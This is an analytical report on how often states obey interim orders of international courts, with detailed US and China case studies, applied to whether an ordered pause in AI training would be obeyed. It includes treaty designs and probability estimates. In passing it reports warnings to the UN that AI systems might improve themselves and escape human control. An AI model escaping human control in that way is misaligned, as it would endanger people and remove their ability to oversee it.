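Białowieża is the closest call under the lenient rule. France does not count as complying because it ended its atmospheric tests only once it had none left to carry out, and Poland had done most of the logging it wanted before it stopped. Poland still counts because it could have sought permission to log more, and the threat of a fine probably discouraged it. A stricter coder would treat the two cases alike, which would lower the lenient rate to 57 per cent.

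Vague orders also make compliance harder to grade. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* recounts that when the ICJ told Israel in January 2024 to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocide in Gaza, observers asked which military or administrative steps the order meant. Llamzon makes a similar point about final judgments. Unless a state is lying about what it has done, most disputes over compliance probably come from wording that allows more than one reasonable reading. Two coders can then agree on every fact and still grade the state differently. It helps if they write down their reading of the order before they look at what the state did, because a coder who knows the outcome may choose the reading that fits it.

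Whether a state is coded as compliant also depends on when the coder checks. After the order on Ukraine, a Kremlin spokesman immediately said that Russia could not take it into account. Webb also cites a Ukrainian official who expected Russia to comply one day as a condition of rejoining the "family of civilised nations". Under a rule that allows late compliance, Russia's compliance would still be undecided. Such a rule makes little sense for an order meant to prevent killing or fallout while the case is pending.

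### Orders that never enter the count, and some that perhaps should not

Counts of granted orders leave out governments that give way before the judges rule. They also leave out disputes in which the stronger state had never accepted any court's jurisdiction. This second omission makes states look more obedient than they would if anyone could sue them.

Applicants' motives distort compliance rates in a less obvious way. Saengkrai and Yüksel note that a state may bring a case mainly to win an interim order, which it can use to press for a settlement or gain political credit at home. The ruling on the Mejlis strengthens this incentive, because Ukraine lost its claim about the ban but still won a finding that Russia had breached the interim order. An applicant therefore has a reason to seek an order even if it expects the other state to defy it. If many applicants think this way, a low compliance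 rate partly reflects which disputes they choose to bring.

### Effects beyond obedience

It may be wrong to judge interim orders by compliance alone. Alexianu made this argument shortly after the first order on Gaza, and named three things an order can do even if the state ignores it. It can lead other governments, parliaments and national courts to put pressure on the state. It gives both sides information about how strong the case is, which affects how they litigate and negotiate. It also publicly restates shared rules with the backing of judges from six continents.

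After the International Court of Justice's 2022 order against Russia, the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions that referred to it, by large majorities, and the war went on. Alexianu expected pressure to have more effect on Israel, which appeared in court and depends on Western allies. On the eve of the hearings, Israel's attorney general had warned that calls to harm civilians deliberately might be criminal. The warning is evidence that the lawsuit affected what officials said, but it came before the order and isn't evidence about how the army fought.

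Iran ignored the 1951 order, but when the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company went to national courts to stop oil cargoes from moving, it cited the order as evidence that it owned the oil. The French case probably influenced how ministers worded their promise to stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere.

Alexianu's argument is a persuasive reason not to call a disobeyed order worthless, but it is much weaker as a measure of success, because almost any order will produce some statement, resolution or headline, and nobody has said what result would count as failure. The value of a disobeyed order also depends on its purpose. The company's lawyers could still use one to pursue tankers, since the dispute was about money and title. Australia had wanted to keep fallout off its territory, but two more series of tests had already deposited it there by the time France made its promise.

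## The United States and China before international courts

An order to pause AI training would achieve little if the United States or China ignored it, but neither state appears among the fourteen disputes graded above. No international court has made an interim order against either of them in a dispute over resources or the environment, so evidence of whether they would obey one has to come from other fields. Nobody can take the United States to ITLOS without its agreement because it has never joined UNCLOS.

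By 2018 the ICJ had made six interim orders against the United States, including the one in *LaGrand*. They concerned a covert war, death sentences and economic sanctions. China has received one. In January 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ordered it to protect Belgian residents and their property, after the government in Peking had ended an old treaty with Belgium. China did not appear. Within six weeks the two governments had agreed on temporary arrangements, and the court's president cancelled the order. Today's government in Beijing has never been under an interim order, so the best evidence of how it would treat one is its response to a final award over the South China Sea.

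### Nicaragua's case

In early 1984 the CIA laid mines in Nicaragua's harbours as part of a campaign against the left-wing Sandinista government. The campaign also included arming rebels known as the contras. Nicaragua sued on 9 April. American lawyers appeared and asked the judges to strike the case from the list, and the judges unanimously refused.

*Letter dated 10 May 1984 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (Chamorro Mora, 1984), sent to the Security Council on the day of the order, reproduces the order's text and votes. The judges unanimously told the United States to stop blocking or endangering access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines. They added, by fourteen votes to one, that military and paramilitary activities forbidden by international law should not jeopardise Nicaragua's sovereignty. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted against. The judges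 also told both governments not to aggravate the dispute.

The United States obeyed the part of the 1984 order that concerned Nicaragua's ports. In its final judgment, the International Court of Justice (1986) noted that nobody had complained of further mining. But American officials had said the month before the order that the mining was over, and both houses of Congress had passed resolutions against funding it, so this part of the order required Washington to stop something it had already stopped.

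The United States continued to support the contras, which was a central part of its policy. Nicaragua complained to the court on 25 June 1984 and asked for further measures. Three weeks later the court's president replied that the request should wait until the judges had ruled on jurisdiction, and Nicaragua never raised it again. In May 1985 the United States banned trade with Nicaragua. The judges later found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States had given notice to end the treaty on the day it announced the embargo, but the treaty required a year's notice.

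The 1986 judgment went heavily against the United States, finding that it had used force unlawfully, but did not declare a breach of the interim order. The Court said only that each party must "take the Court's indications seriously into account". It avoided deciding whether its interim orders were binding, a question it settled fifteen years later in *LaGrand*.

The United States had already withdrawn from the case on 18 January 1985, after the judges ruled in November 1984 that they had jurisdiction. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a folder from the files of White House lawyer John Roberts, contains a draft of the statement explaining the withdrawal. In the draft, the government argued that Nicaragua had never validly accepted the court's jurisdiction itself, that the conflict was political and unsuited to judges, and that the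 United States was helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves. The draft also said that the evidence against Nicaragua was secret and that the government would not show it to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

The jurisdictional argument had some merit, since five of the sixteen judges accepted at least part of it. The argument about intelligence is harder to assess from outside, but a government could make it about almost any security programme.

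In the draft, the United States promised only to "clarify" its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction, which let other states sue it without its consent to each case. It ended that acceptance in October 1985. After the 1986 judgment, it vetoed two Security Council resolutions calling for compliance, and it never paid the damages the court ordered.

### Death sentences and American law

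Four of the six orders concerned foreign nationals on death row whom American officials had not told of their right to consular help. The first involved Angel Breard, a Paraguayan whom Virginia planned to execute for murder on 14 April 1998. On 9 April the ICJ unanimously told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution while the case was pending.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked Virginia's governor to postpone Breard's execution, partly to protect Americans arrested abroad, but the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that it had no legal basis for stopping the execution. The justices refused a stay and wrote that whether to wait for the ICJ was the governor's choice. He declined to wait, and Virginia executed Breard that evening. The federal government did less for Walter LaGrand eleven months later, when it forwarded the ICJ's order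 to Arizona without comment.

Mexico obtained the third such order in February 2003, on behalf of three of its nationals. This is the one clear case in which American conduct matched an interim order throughout. All three men were alive when the ICJ gave its final judgment in March 2004, but no state had set an execution date for any of them when the court issued the order. The judgment told the United States to reconsider the convictions and sentences of about fifty Mexicans. Oklahoma's governor spared one of the three men in May 2004 and cited the judgment among the reasons. In March 2005 the United States withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue.

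President George W. Bush nevertheless instructed state courts to carry out the judgment. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. In March 2008, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas in *Medellín v. Texas*. Roberts, by then Chief Justice, wrote the opinion. He accepted that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law allowing them to, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own.

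Mexico asked the ICJ to interpret its earlier judgment, and on 16 July 2008 the court ordered the United States, by seven votes to five, to ensure that Medellín and four other Mexicans were not executed while it considered the request. The secretary of state and the attorney general had already asked Texas to act. Governor Rick Perry's office replied that the ICJ had no standing in Texas. On 5 August the Supreme Court refused a stay by five votes to four, and Texas executed Medellín that night. The majority noted that neither Congress nor the Texas legislature was close to acting and that the Justice Department had not asked the justices to intervene.

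In January 2009 the ICJ rejected Mexico's request for an interpretation but unanimously found that the United States had broken the interim order. Buergenthal, the American judge in *LaGrand*, had voted against making the order but joined the finding. The other four men were still alive when the proceedings ended, but Texas later executed three of them.

How far these cases reflect the federal government's will is debatable. Both Albright and Bush's cabinet wanted the executions delayed, but governors went ahead with them. Still, the federal government did not use all its powers. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court in 1998 and 1999 that courts could not enforce the orders, and they said nothing in the final stage of the 2008 case. Since *Medellín*, Congress could have made the international court's decisions enforceable but has not.

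American law therefore gives an interim order no direct effect. A company or state government that ignores one breaks no American law unless a statute or lawful federal order requires compliance. In 1988, a federal appeals court similarly refused to let private citizens enforce the 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case against their own government.

### Iran's sanctions case

The president controlled the sanctions on Iran, so federalism cannot explain the government's conduct in that dispute. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and announced that the sanctions lifted under it would return. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship, signed when the Shah was an American ally.

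On 3 October 2018 the ICJ made a much narrower order than Iran wanted. It required the United States to remove obstacles that the reimposed sanctions created for exports to Iran of medicine, medical devices, food, farm goods and whatever civil aircraft needed to fly safely, and to ensure that payments for these goods could go through. The judges were unanimous, including the one the United States had appointed for the case.

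Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty, a step he called "39 years overdue". He said that the court had no jurisdiction and that the existing exemptions for humanitarian goods and flight safety would stay. The order still bound the United States, because the treaty had a year to run and ending it could not remove a case already filed. In 2021 the court confirmed its jurisdiction.

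It is hard to say whether the United States obeyed. American law already exempted most food and medicine, so on paper existing policy met much of the order. But Iran complained that foreign banks refused even permitted payments for fear of American penalties, a problem that general exemptions do little to solve. In September 2019 the Treasury made such payments harder by imposing counter-terrorism sanctions on Iran's central bank, and it took five months to issue a licence that allowed humanitarian trade through the bank again. A government trying to carry out the order would probably have issued the licence when it imposed the sanctions.

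The United States had itself relied on the 1955 treaty when it sued Iran in 1979 over the hostages in its Tehran embassy. The treaty was one of its main grounds, along with two protocols to the conventions on diplomatic and consular relations. The United States won an interim order within weeks, in which the court also told both governments not to increase the tension. In April 1980, while the judges were writing their final judgment, American forces tried to rescue the hostages. The judges remarked that an operation of that kind was likely to undermine respect for the judicial process, but did not rule on whether it was lawful.

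By the end of 3 October 2018, the United States had left or announced it was leaving all three agreements that gave the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction in the Tehran hostages case. It left the consular protocol after losing a case to Mexico. On 3 October it announced its withdrawal from its treaty with Iran and from the diplomatic protocol, the latter after the Palestinians had sued over the American embassy in Jerusalem. France similarly withdrew its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1974. Withdrawal does not cancel an existing order, but it reduces the number of later cases in which a state can ask for one.

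### China and the South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines started an arbitration against China under UNCLOS on 22 January 2013. It challenged China's claim to historic rights within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea, and China's treatment of Filipino fishermen and of coral reefs. China returned the papers four weeks later and took no part in the proceedings.

China set out its reasons in a position paper of December 2014. It argued that the real dispute was about who owned the islands, which UNCLOS does not govern, and that China and the Philippines had agreed to settle their differences by negotiation. It also argued that even if the convention did apply, the case was really about a sea boundary, a subject China had excluded from compulsory settlement in 2006 by a declaration under Article 298. This third argument was the strongest in form, because the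 convention plainly allows such declarations. The arbitrators answered that the Philippines had asked them what kinds of sea zone each rock or reef could generate, and that they could decide this without drawing a boundary or ruling on who owned anything. They dealt with the objections in a separate stage, as if China had filed them formally.

In its final award of 12 July 2016, the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line. It also found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal, had tolerated the harvesting of endangered giant clams by Chinese boats, and had severely damaged reefs by building artificial islands on seven of them. One of the seven, Mischief Reef, lay in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

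The Philippines never asked for an interim order, so nobody knows how China would have responded to one. China did most of its building on the reefs while the case was pending. The Philippines could have applied once the arbitrators were in place in June 2013, and the dredgers arrived within about a year. It may have doubted that an order would stop them, or feared losing on jurisdiction at an early stage. The arbitrators later held that a state must not aggravate a dispute during proceedings, even without an order, and that China had broken this duty. During the case, China had created almost 13 square kilometres of land and destroyed evidence of what the reefs had been like. A government that builds that fast during a lawsuit is unlikely to stop for an interim order from judges it does not recognise.

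China declared the award "null and void". Phan and Nguyen point out in *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2017) that the Philippines itself soon dismissed its victory as "a piece of paper". Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president two weeks before the award, wanted Chinese investment.

### The reefs and the fishing since 2016

China has kept all seven of its artificial islands in the Spratly Islands and has put runways on three of them, including Mischief Reef. It had largely finished its large-scale dredging there by the time of the award, so the lack of new islands since is weak evidence of restraint. The Diplomat reported in 2026 that China was rapidly building another island on Antelope Reef. That reef is in the Paracels, which China disputes with Vietnam and which the award did not cover.

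China's conduct on giant clams briefly resembled compliance. The province of Hainan banned trade in them from January 2017, but the clam boats were back on the reefs by late 2018.

In October 2016, after Duterte visited Beijing, Chinese coastguard ships let Filipino boats return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, though not to the lagoon inside it. For several years China's conduct matched part of the award, even though its government denied that the award was legally valid. The best explanation is that Duterte had agreed to set the award aside. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took office in 2022 and began to invoke it again, and access got worse. China put a floating barrier across the entrance to the lagoon in 2023 and announced a nature reserve at the shoal in 2025. If the award had been the reason China allowed access, access should not have worsened when Marcos invoked it.

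In December 2025, according to The Diplomat, five Chinese coastguard ships and several militia vessels harassed 20 Filipino fishing boats at Escoda Shoal, damaging two and injuring three fishermen. Malaysia has reported at least 270 incidents since 2013 in which Chinese vessels harassed vessels from South-East Asian states. China has also made limited local deals in this period, such as the 2024 understanding that lets the Philippines resupply its sailors on a grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal. Neither side gave up a legal claim to reach that understanding. *Can International Tribunals Maintain Impact in an Era of Great Power Competition?* discusses it as a test of whether the award still matters.

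China has behaved differently at the World Trade Organization. In 2014 it lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and it abolished the quotas and duties by the following May. The winning states could have imposed tariffs if China had not complied, and low prices and smuggling had already made the quotas less useful. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, this time citing national security.

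### Do great powers ignore verdicts?

The day before the South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Allison (2016), in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, predicted that China would reject it and argued that this would be normal. Allison claimed that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever complied with a law-of-the-sea ruling by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and that none had ever accepted any international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security.

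The first claim is worded broadly but rests on two rulings, both less than eighteen months old at the time. One was the award against Russia over the Arctic Sunrise, part of which Russia later paid. The other was a 2015 award against Britain, which had declared a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands without properly consulting Mauritius. Allison also left out every order and judgment of ITLOS by naming only one institution.

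The main reply, which Phan makes both alone and with Nguyen, is that permanent members have carried out decisions under UNCLOS even after losing cases that other states brought against them. Phan and Nguyen cite two French cases and one Russian case over seized fishing boats, and the case over Britain's MOX plant. Koh (2016), a Singaporean diplomat who presided over the conference that completed UNCLOS, goes through a similar list in *The great powers and the rule of law*.

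In 2000 ITLOS cut the security that France demanded for the fishing boat Monte Confurco from 56.4 million francs to 18 million, about 2.4 million dollars. (Koh's article gives both franc sums a thousand times too low.) In 2007 it cut the security that Russia demanded for the Hoshinmaru from 22 million roubles to 10 million, about 400,000 dollars. France and Russia gave up very little by obeying, as in other prompt-release cases, and Britain kept its MOX plant. These cases refute the view that great powers never obey, but they do not test Allison's second claim, because no government would call them a threat to its sovereignty or security.

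Koh's older examples are more mixed. France accepted a 1953 ICJ judgment that gave Britain the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the Channel. This was a literal loss of sovereignty, so it contradicts Allison's wording. But France had agreed to put the question to the court, and hardly anyone lived there. Koh writes that France carried out two more nuclear tests before stopping, but it carried out two more series of tests.

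A better example from the United States is the Gulf of Maine case. In October 1984, while the United States was resisting Nicaragua's case, a chamber of the ICJ drew the boundary between American and Canadian waters in the Gulf. The United States had claimed all of Georges Bank, one of the richest fishing grounds in the Atlantic, and lost about a sixth of it, including valuable scallop beds. It accepted the line despite the loss to New England's fishing industry, and American boats left. The draft statement on Nicaragua cites the case as the proper way to use the court. However, the United States and Canada had chosen the court and the question together, which rarely happens with interim orders.

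Nicaragua's case against the United States is the hardest for both sides of the debate over whether great powers comply. *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?*, an opinion piece in the Philippine Inquirer, argues that the United States complied in effect, because Nicaragua settled and withdrew its claim. Koh adds that President George H. W. Bush gave Nicaragua 500 million dollars in aid, more than the 370.2 million it had demanded as a first instalment of damages. But the money came only after Nicaraguan voters had replaced the Sandinistas in 1990 with a government Washington liked, which gave the United States most of what it had been fighting for. Nguyen, in a separate article, regards this case as a closer parallel to China's than the Arctic Sunrise, which was an isolated incident. He argues that great powers have eventually complied "to a certain extent" even with rulings they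 first defied. Compliance that late defeats the purpose of an interim order, which applies only until the court decides the case.

The cases here largely support Allison's second claim. Its wording also partly protects it from counterexamples, because whenever a great power obeys, a defender can say that the ruling did not infringe anything the government thought vital. A more useful version would leave out the government's own view and predict that great powers obey when the loss is limited or when they chose the court. That prediction fits every case here except the executions, which the United States carried out even though postponing them would have done it very little harm.

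### Which of the five can still be sued

Most cases never reach this point, because the ICJ cannot hear a case against a state without its consent. In 1985 the United States and Britain were the only permanent members that accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Llamzon found that Britain was the only one in 2007, and it still is.

| Permanent member | ICJ compulsory jurisdiction | UNCLOS |
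|---|---|---|
| Britain | Accepts, with exceptions | Member, excludes military disputes |
| France | Withdrew in 1974 | Member, excludes boundaries and military disputes |
| United States | Withdrew in 1985 | Not a member |
| Russia | Never accepted | Member, excludes boundaries and military disputes |
| China | Disowned an earlier government's acceptance in 1972 | Member, excludes boundaries and military disputes |

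The remaining route to the ICJ is a treaty with a clause that sends disputes there. Ukraine used the clause in the Genocide Convention against Russia, but the United States and China both opted out of that clause when they joined the convention.

Britain has also widened the exceptions in its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. The judges dismissed the case in October 2016 by the narrowest possible margin. In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the United States, Russia, China and France agree to be judged in the same case.

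## What the record predicts for an ordered pause in AI training

No international court has clear jurisdiction over AI training today. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and it is home to Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, so a case against it is at least imaginable. The applicant would also have to accept compulsory jurisdiction, avoid Britain's exceptions, and probably rely on a general rule such as a state's duty to prevent serious harm to others. The ICJ applied that duty to greenhouse gases in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, but no court has applied it to AI training. An order against Britain would also leave American and Chinese developers free to continue.

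### Where an order could come from

A state suing the United States or China would need a treaty that covers AI training, binds both sides and sends disputes to a court, and no such treaty exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves its members to settle disputes by negotiation or other means they choose. China belongs to UNCLOS, and ITLOS advised in 2024 that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution under that treaty, so a neighbouring state might sue over the coal plants that supply Chinese data centres. But an order in that case would limit emissions, and a developer could comply by switching to nuclear power and continue training.

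If the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace, it can bind all member states without their consent, and in principle it could order them all to halt training above a certain size. On 23 September 2026, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for global cooperation. But any of the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, so the Council could order a pause in the United States or China only if that government had already agreed to one. It could much more easily order a pause in countries without a veto, but they train far fewer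 of the most powerful models.

The two governments could also consent in advance by signing a new treaty. Researchers have published several drafts, and the most detailed one gives a technical body the power to order a pause and leaves courts out.

### What the draft agreements provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would start with the United States and China and measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training runs above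 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that 50 to 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve such a run in writing before it started, and either could refuse. Interim orders usually halt activities already under way, but this run could not begin until the rival agreed, so there would be no order to obey at that stage. If monitoring later revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, a Coalition Technical Body could order the developer to pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe to continue. This is the power in the draft that most resembles an interim order.

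An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, supervises the technical body that can order a pause, and each member can veto the body's decisions. The United States could therefore veto a pause on an American training run as soon as the technical body ordered it. In an emergency, the body's director can tighten the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

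A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining government could turn to the Executive Council, which could demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council would make all its active decisions by consensus, and the article on disputes doesn't require an accused member to step aside, so a finding that China had broken the treaty would seem to need China's vote. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for this article, encourages members to take disputes to the ICJ, but their own text has no such clause.

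Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act against them without the Council's approval. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, and after that it may sabotage or bomb the data centre. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. France risked an unfavourable judgment when it ignored the ICJ's order on nuclear fallout, whereas a state that ignored this treaty would risk an air strike. That threat ought to make states take compliance more seriously, but it might also stop governments from signing.

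In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a similar cap on computing power but assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips. The great powers would then face only minor material pressure and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States, Russia and China have each accepted damage to theirs when a ruling affected something they cared about, so reputation is a weak basis for the arrangement. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

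Other proposals would give the power to halt training to different bodies. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti worked on, would ban AI systems above a set amount of computing power, so it depends less on anyone ordering a halt in time.

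The length of a training run explains the short deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft. That length is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip. The draft's reference chip, the Nvidia H100, performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

- 10²² FLOP on 16 chips: 10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 632,000 seconds, or about a week.
- 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (10⁴ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours.
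- 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 1,010,000 seconds, or 12 days.

Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At half speed, the largest of these runs would finish in a little over three weeks. Even in the tuna case, which ITLOS handled quickly, the compulsory wait and the proceedings together took six weeks. A developer could therefore finish the run before the judges ordered a pause.

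### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from agreeing to any of these drafts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026, ahead of a summit in Washington. They agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two governments had already held their first dialogue on AI, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

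The summit ended on 25 September without a binding agreement on AI. Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That night the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version has almost the same wording but calls it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, quotes both). The difference is small, but a treaty that caps training would need far more agreement on definitions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points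 out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, just after the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

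MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a staged path to its proposed treaty. These talks cover parts of the early stages, which include a joint declaration and secure lines between officials. The stages that matter for a pause come later, when the two governments warn each other of large training runs and then negotiate limits that each can check. The governments have not yet announced any limit on training.

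### Six features compared

Six features of the situation would affect how a government responded, whoever gave the order. The table compares an AI training pause with four of the earlier disputes.

| Feature | AI training pause | France, fallout | Singapore, reclamation | Japan, tuna | Ghana, oil wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | High, and rising with length | High until underground tests were ready | Low, since work went on | Modest | A delay to new wells |
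| Strategic value | Very high | Very high | Modest | Low | Moderate |
| Visibility of a breach | Partial: outsiders see the building, not the computation | Complete | Good | Poor: Japan supplied the figures | Good |
| Precision of the order | Exact, if it sets a FLOP limit | Exact | Vague | Exact on tonnages | Exact |
| Did it bind rivals? | Only a treaty could | No | Both had duties, but only Singapore was building | Yes | Not relevant: nobody else was drilling |
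| Could the government call it its own choice? | Easily | Yes, and it did | Yes | Partly | Yes, by citing the oil price |

The French nuclear tests are the closest match to an ordered pause in AI training. How much a government stood to lose, economically or strategically, has predicted whether it obeyed better than the other features of these cases. Iceland, France and Poland (at Turów) all received precise orders and openly breached them because each government thought it had too much to lose. Ghana obeyed an equally precise order because it could wait for its oil. A government that regards advanced AI as the basis of its future military and economic power is in something like France's position in 1973.

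France could stop testing in the air and keep its weapons programme because it could test underground. AI developers would also have an alternative under a cap on computing power. Finke points out that they would go on improving their data and algorithms, so the cap would not pause AI development. This makes a cap easier to obey but less useful. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit this alternative by also restricting research on better training methods and faster chips. If states obeyed it, the treaty would do much more to prevent superintelligence, but they would have to do much more than the ICJ required of France.

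A breach of an ordered pause would be harder to detect than France's nuclear explosions, which nobody could miss. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions. In this respect a pause is more like the Nicaraguan wetland case, where hardly anyone was there to see the breach.

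The disputes over Singapore's reclamation and Japan's fishing better show how the argument over danger might go. The Johor experts gave both governments a finding that neither could dismiss as the other's propaganda, and joint experts could do the same for a training run if they worked much faster. Without them, judges have to act on disputed science, as they did over Japan's tuna fishing. AI researchers are divided too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task. An applicant could probably get an order on such evidence under the low standard the ICJ used for fallout. The opposing government could use the same survey to argue that most experts were not especially worried.

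### An illustrative estimate

To obey openly, a government has to accept the jurisdiction of whoever gave the order, take part in the proceedings, stop training, and stop on time. Each range below assumes that the government has already taken the earlier steps. The ranges are illustrative guesses, informed by the fourteen graded disputes and by how the United States and China have behaved in other cases, and another reader of the same record could defend different ones. The middle column gives the ranges if some court finds a way to order either country to pause today. The right-hand column gives them if both governments have signed a treaty that limits both, puts inspectors on site, and makes each halt last 90 days unless they renew it.

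| Step | Order today | Order under such a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts jurisdiction | 5–15% | 60–85% |
| Takes part, if it accepts | 80–95% | 90–98% |
| Stops, if it takes part | 20–50% | 40–75% |
| Stops on time, if it stops | 25–50% | 50–80% |
| All four | 0.2–4% | 11–50% |

The last row multiplies the steps. For an order today, the low end is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.002, and the high end is 0.15 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.036. The low figure for accepting jurisdiction reflects how the United States responded to Nicaragua and Iran, and how China responded to the Philippines. All seven states that accepted they were bound obeyed at least in part, but none had to give up anything its government thought vital, so the figure for stopping is much lower than their record would suggest. Only two of the seven, India and Ghana, clearly acted on time.

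The chain leaves out governments that stop while denying that they have to. Of the five states that flatly denied being bound, only Russia did roughly this, over the Arctic Sunrise, and it was late. If a government that rejects jurisdiction has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of stopping anyway, and a 10 to 30 per cent chance of stopping on time if it does, this adds between 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.051 for an order today. The total chance of a timely pause is then between just under 1 and 9 per cent. More than half of that comes from governments that would never admit to obeying, which suggests that an order today would work better if it left them room to deny that they were obeying.

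Under the treaty, the same addition hardly changes the total, which is 11 to 51 per cent. But that figure is conditional on a treaty that does not exist. Governments also tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep, so some of the improvement comes from which governments would sign rather than from the treaty's effect on them. If the chance of such a treaty in the next few years were one in ten, the chance of both a treaty and timely obedience to an order under it would be between 1 and 5 per cent.

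The ends of these ranges apply only if every guess errs in the same direction. That is more likely than it sounds, because a government hostile to the whole idea would probably score low at every step.

### Why a government might refuse

Both Washington and Beijing appear to regard AI as vital, and no government in the record promptly and completely halted anything it regarded as vital. Berkowitz reports that Trump sees beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race. A government that stopped alone would quickly lose ground to its rival. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause would give the world around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Each government would also suspect the other of training in secret, because it is hard to see what a rival's chips are doing. One expert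 quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War.

An ordered pause in AI training would differ from most of the earlier cases, in which the harm fell on others, as the fallout from French nuclear tests did. An AI system that escaped human control would also endanger the country that trained it, so obeying would protect the government's own people. Only the tuna case was partly similar, since Japan too would have suffered if the stock had collapsed, and Japan did cut its catch. A government that believed AI posed this danger would mainly want to be sure that its rival was stopping too, and an order could set a date for both to stop.

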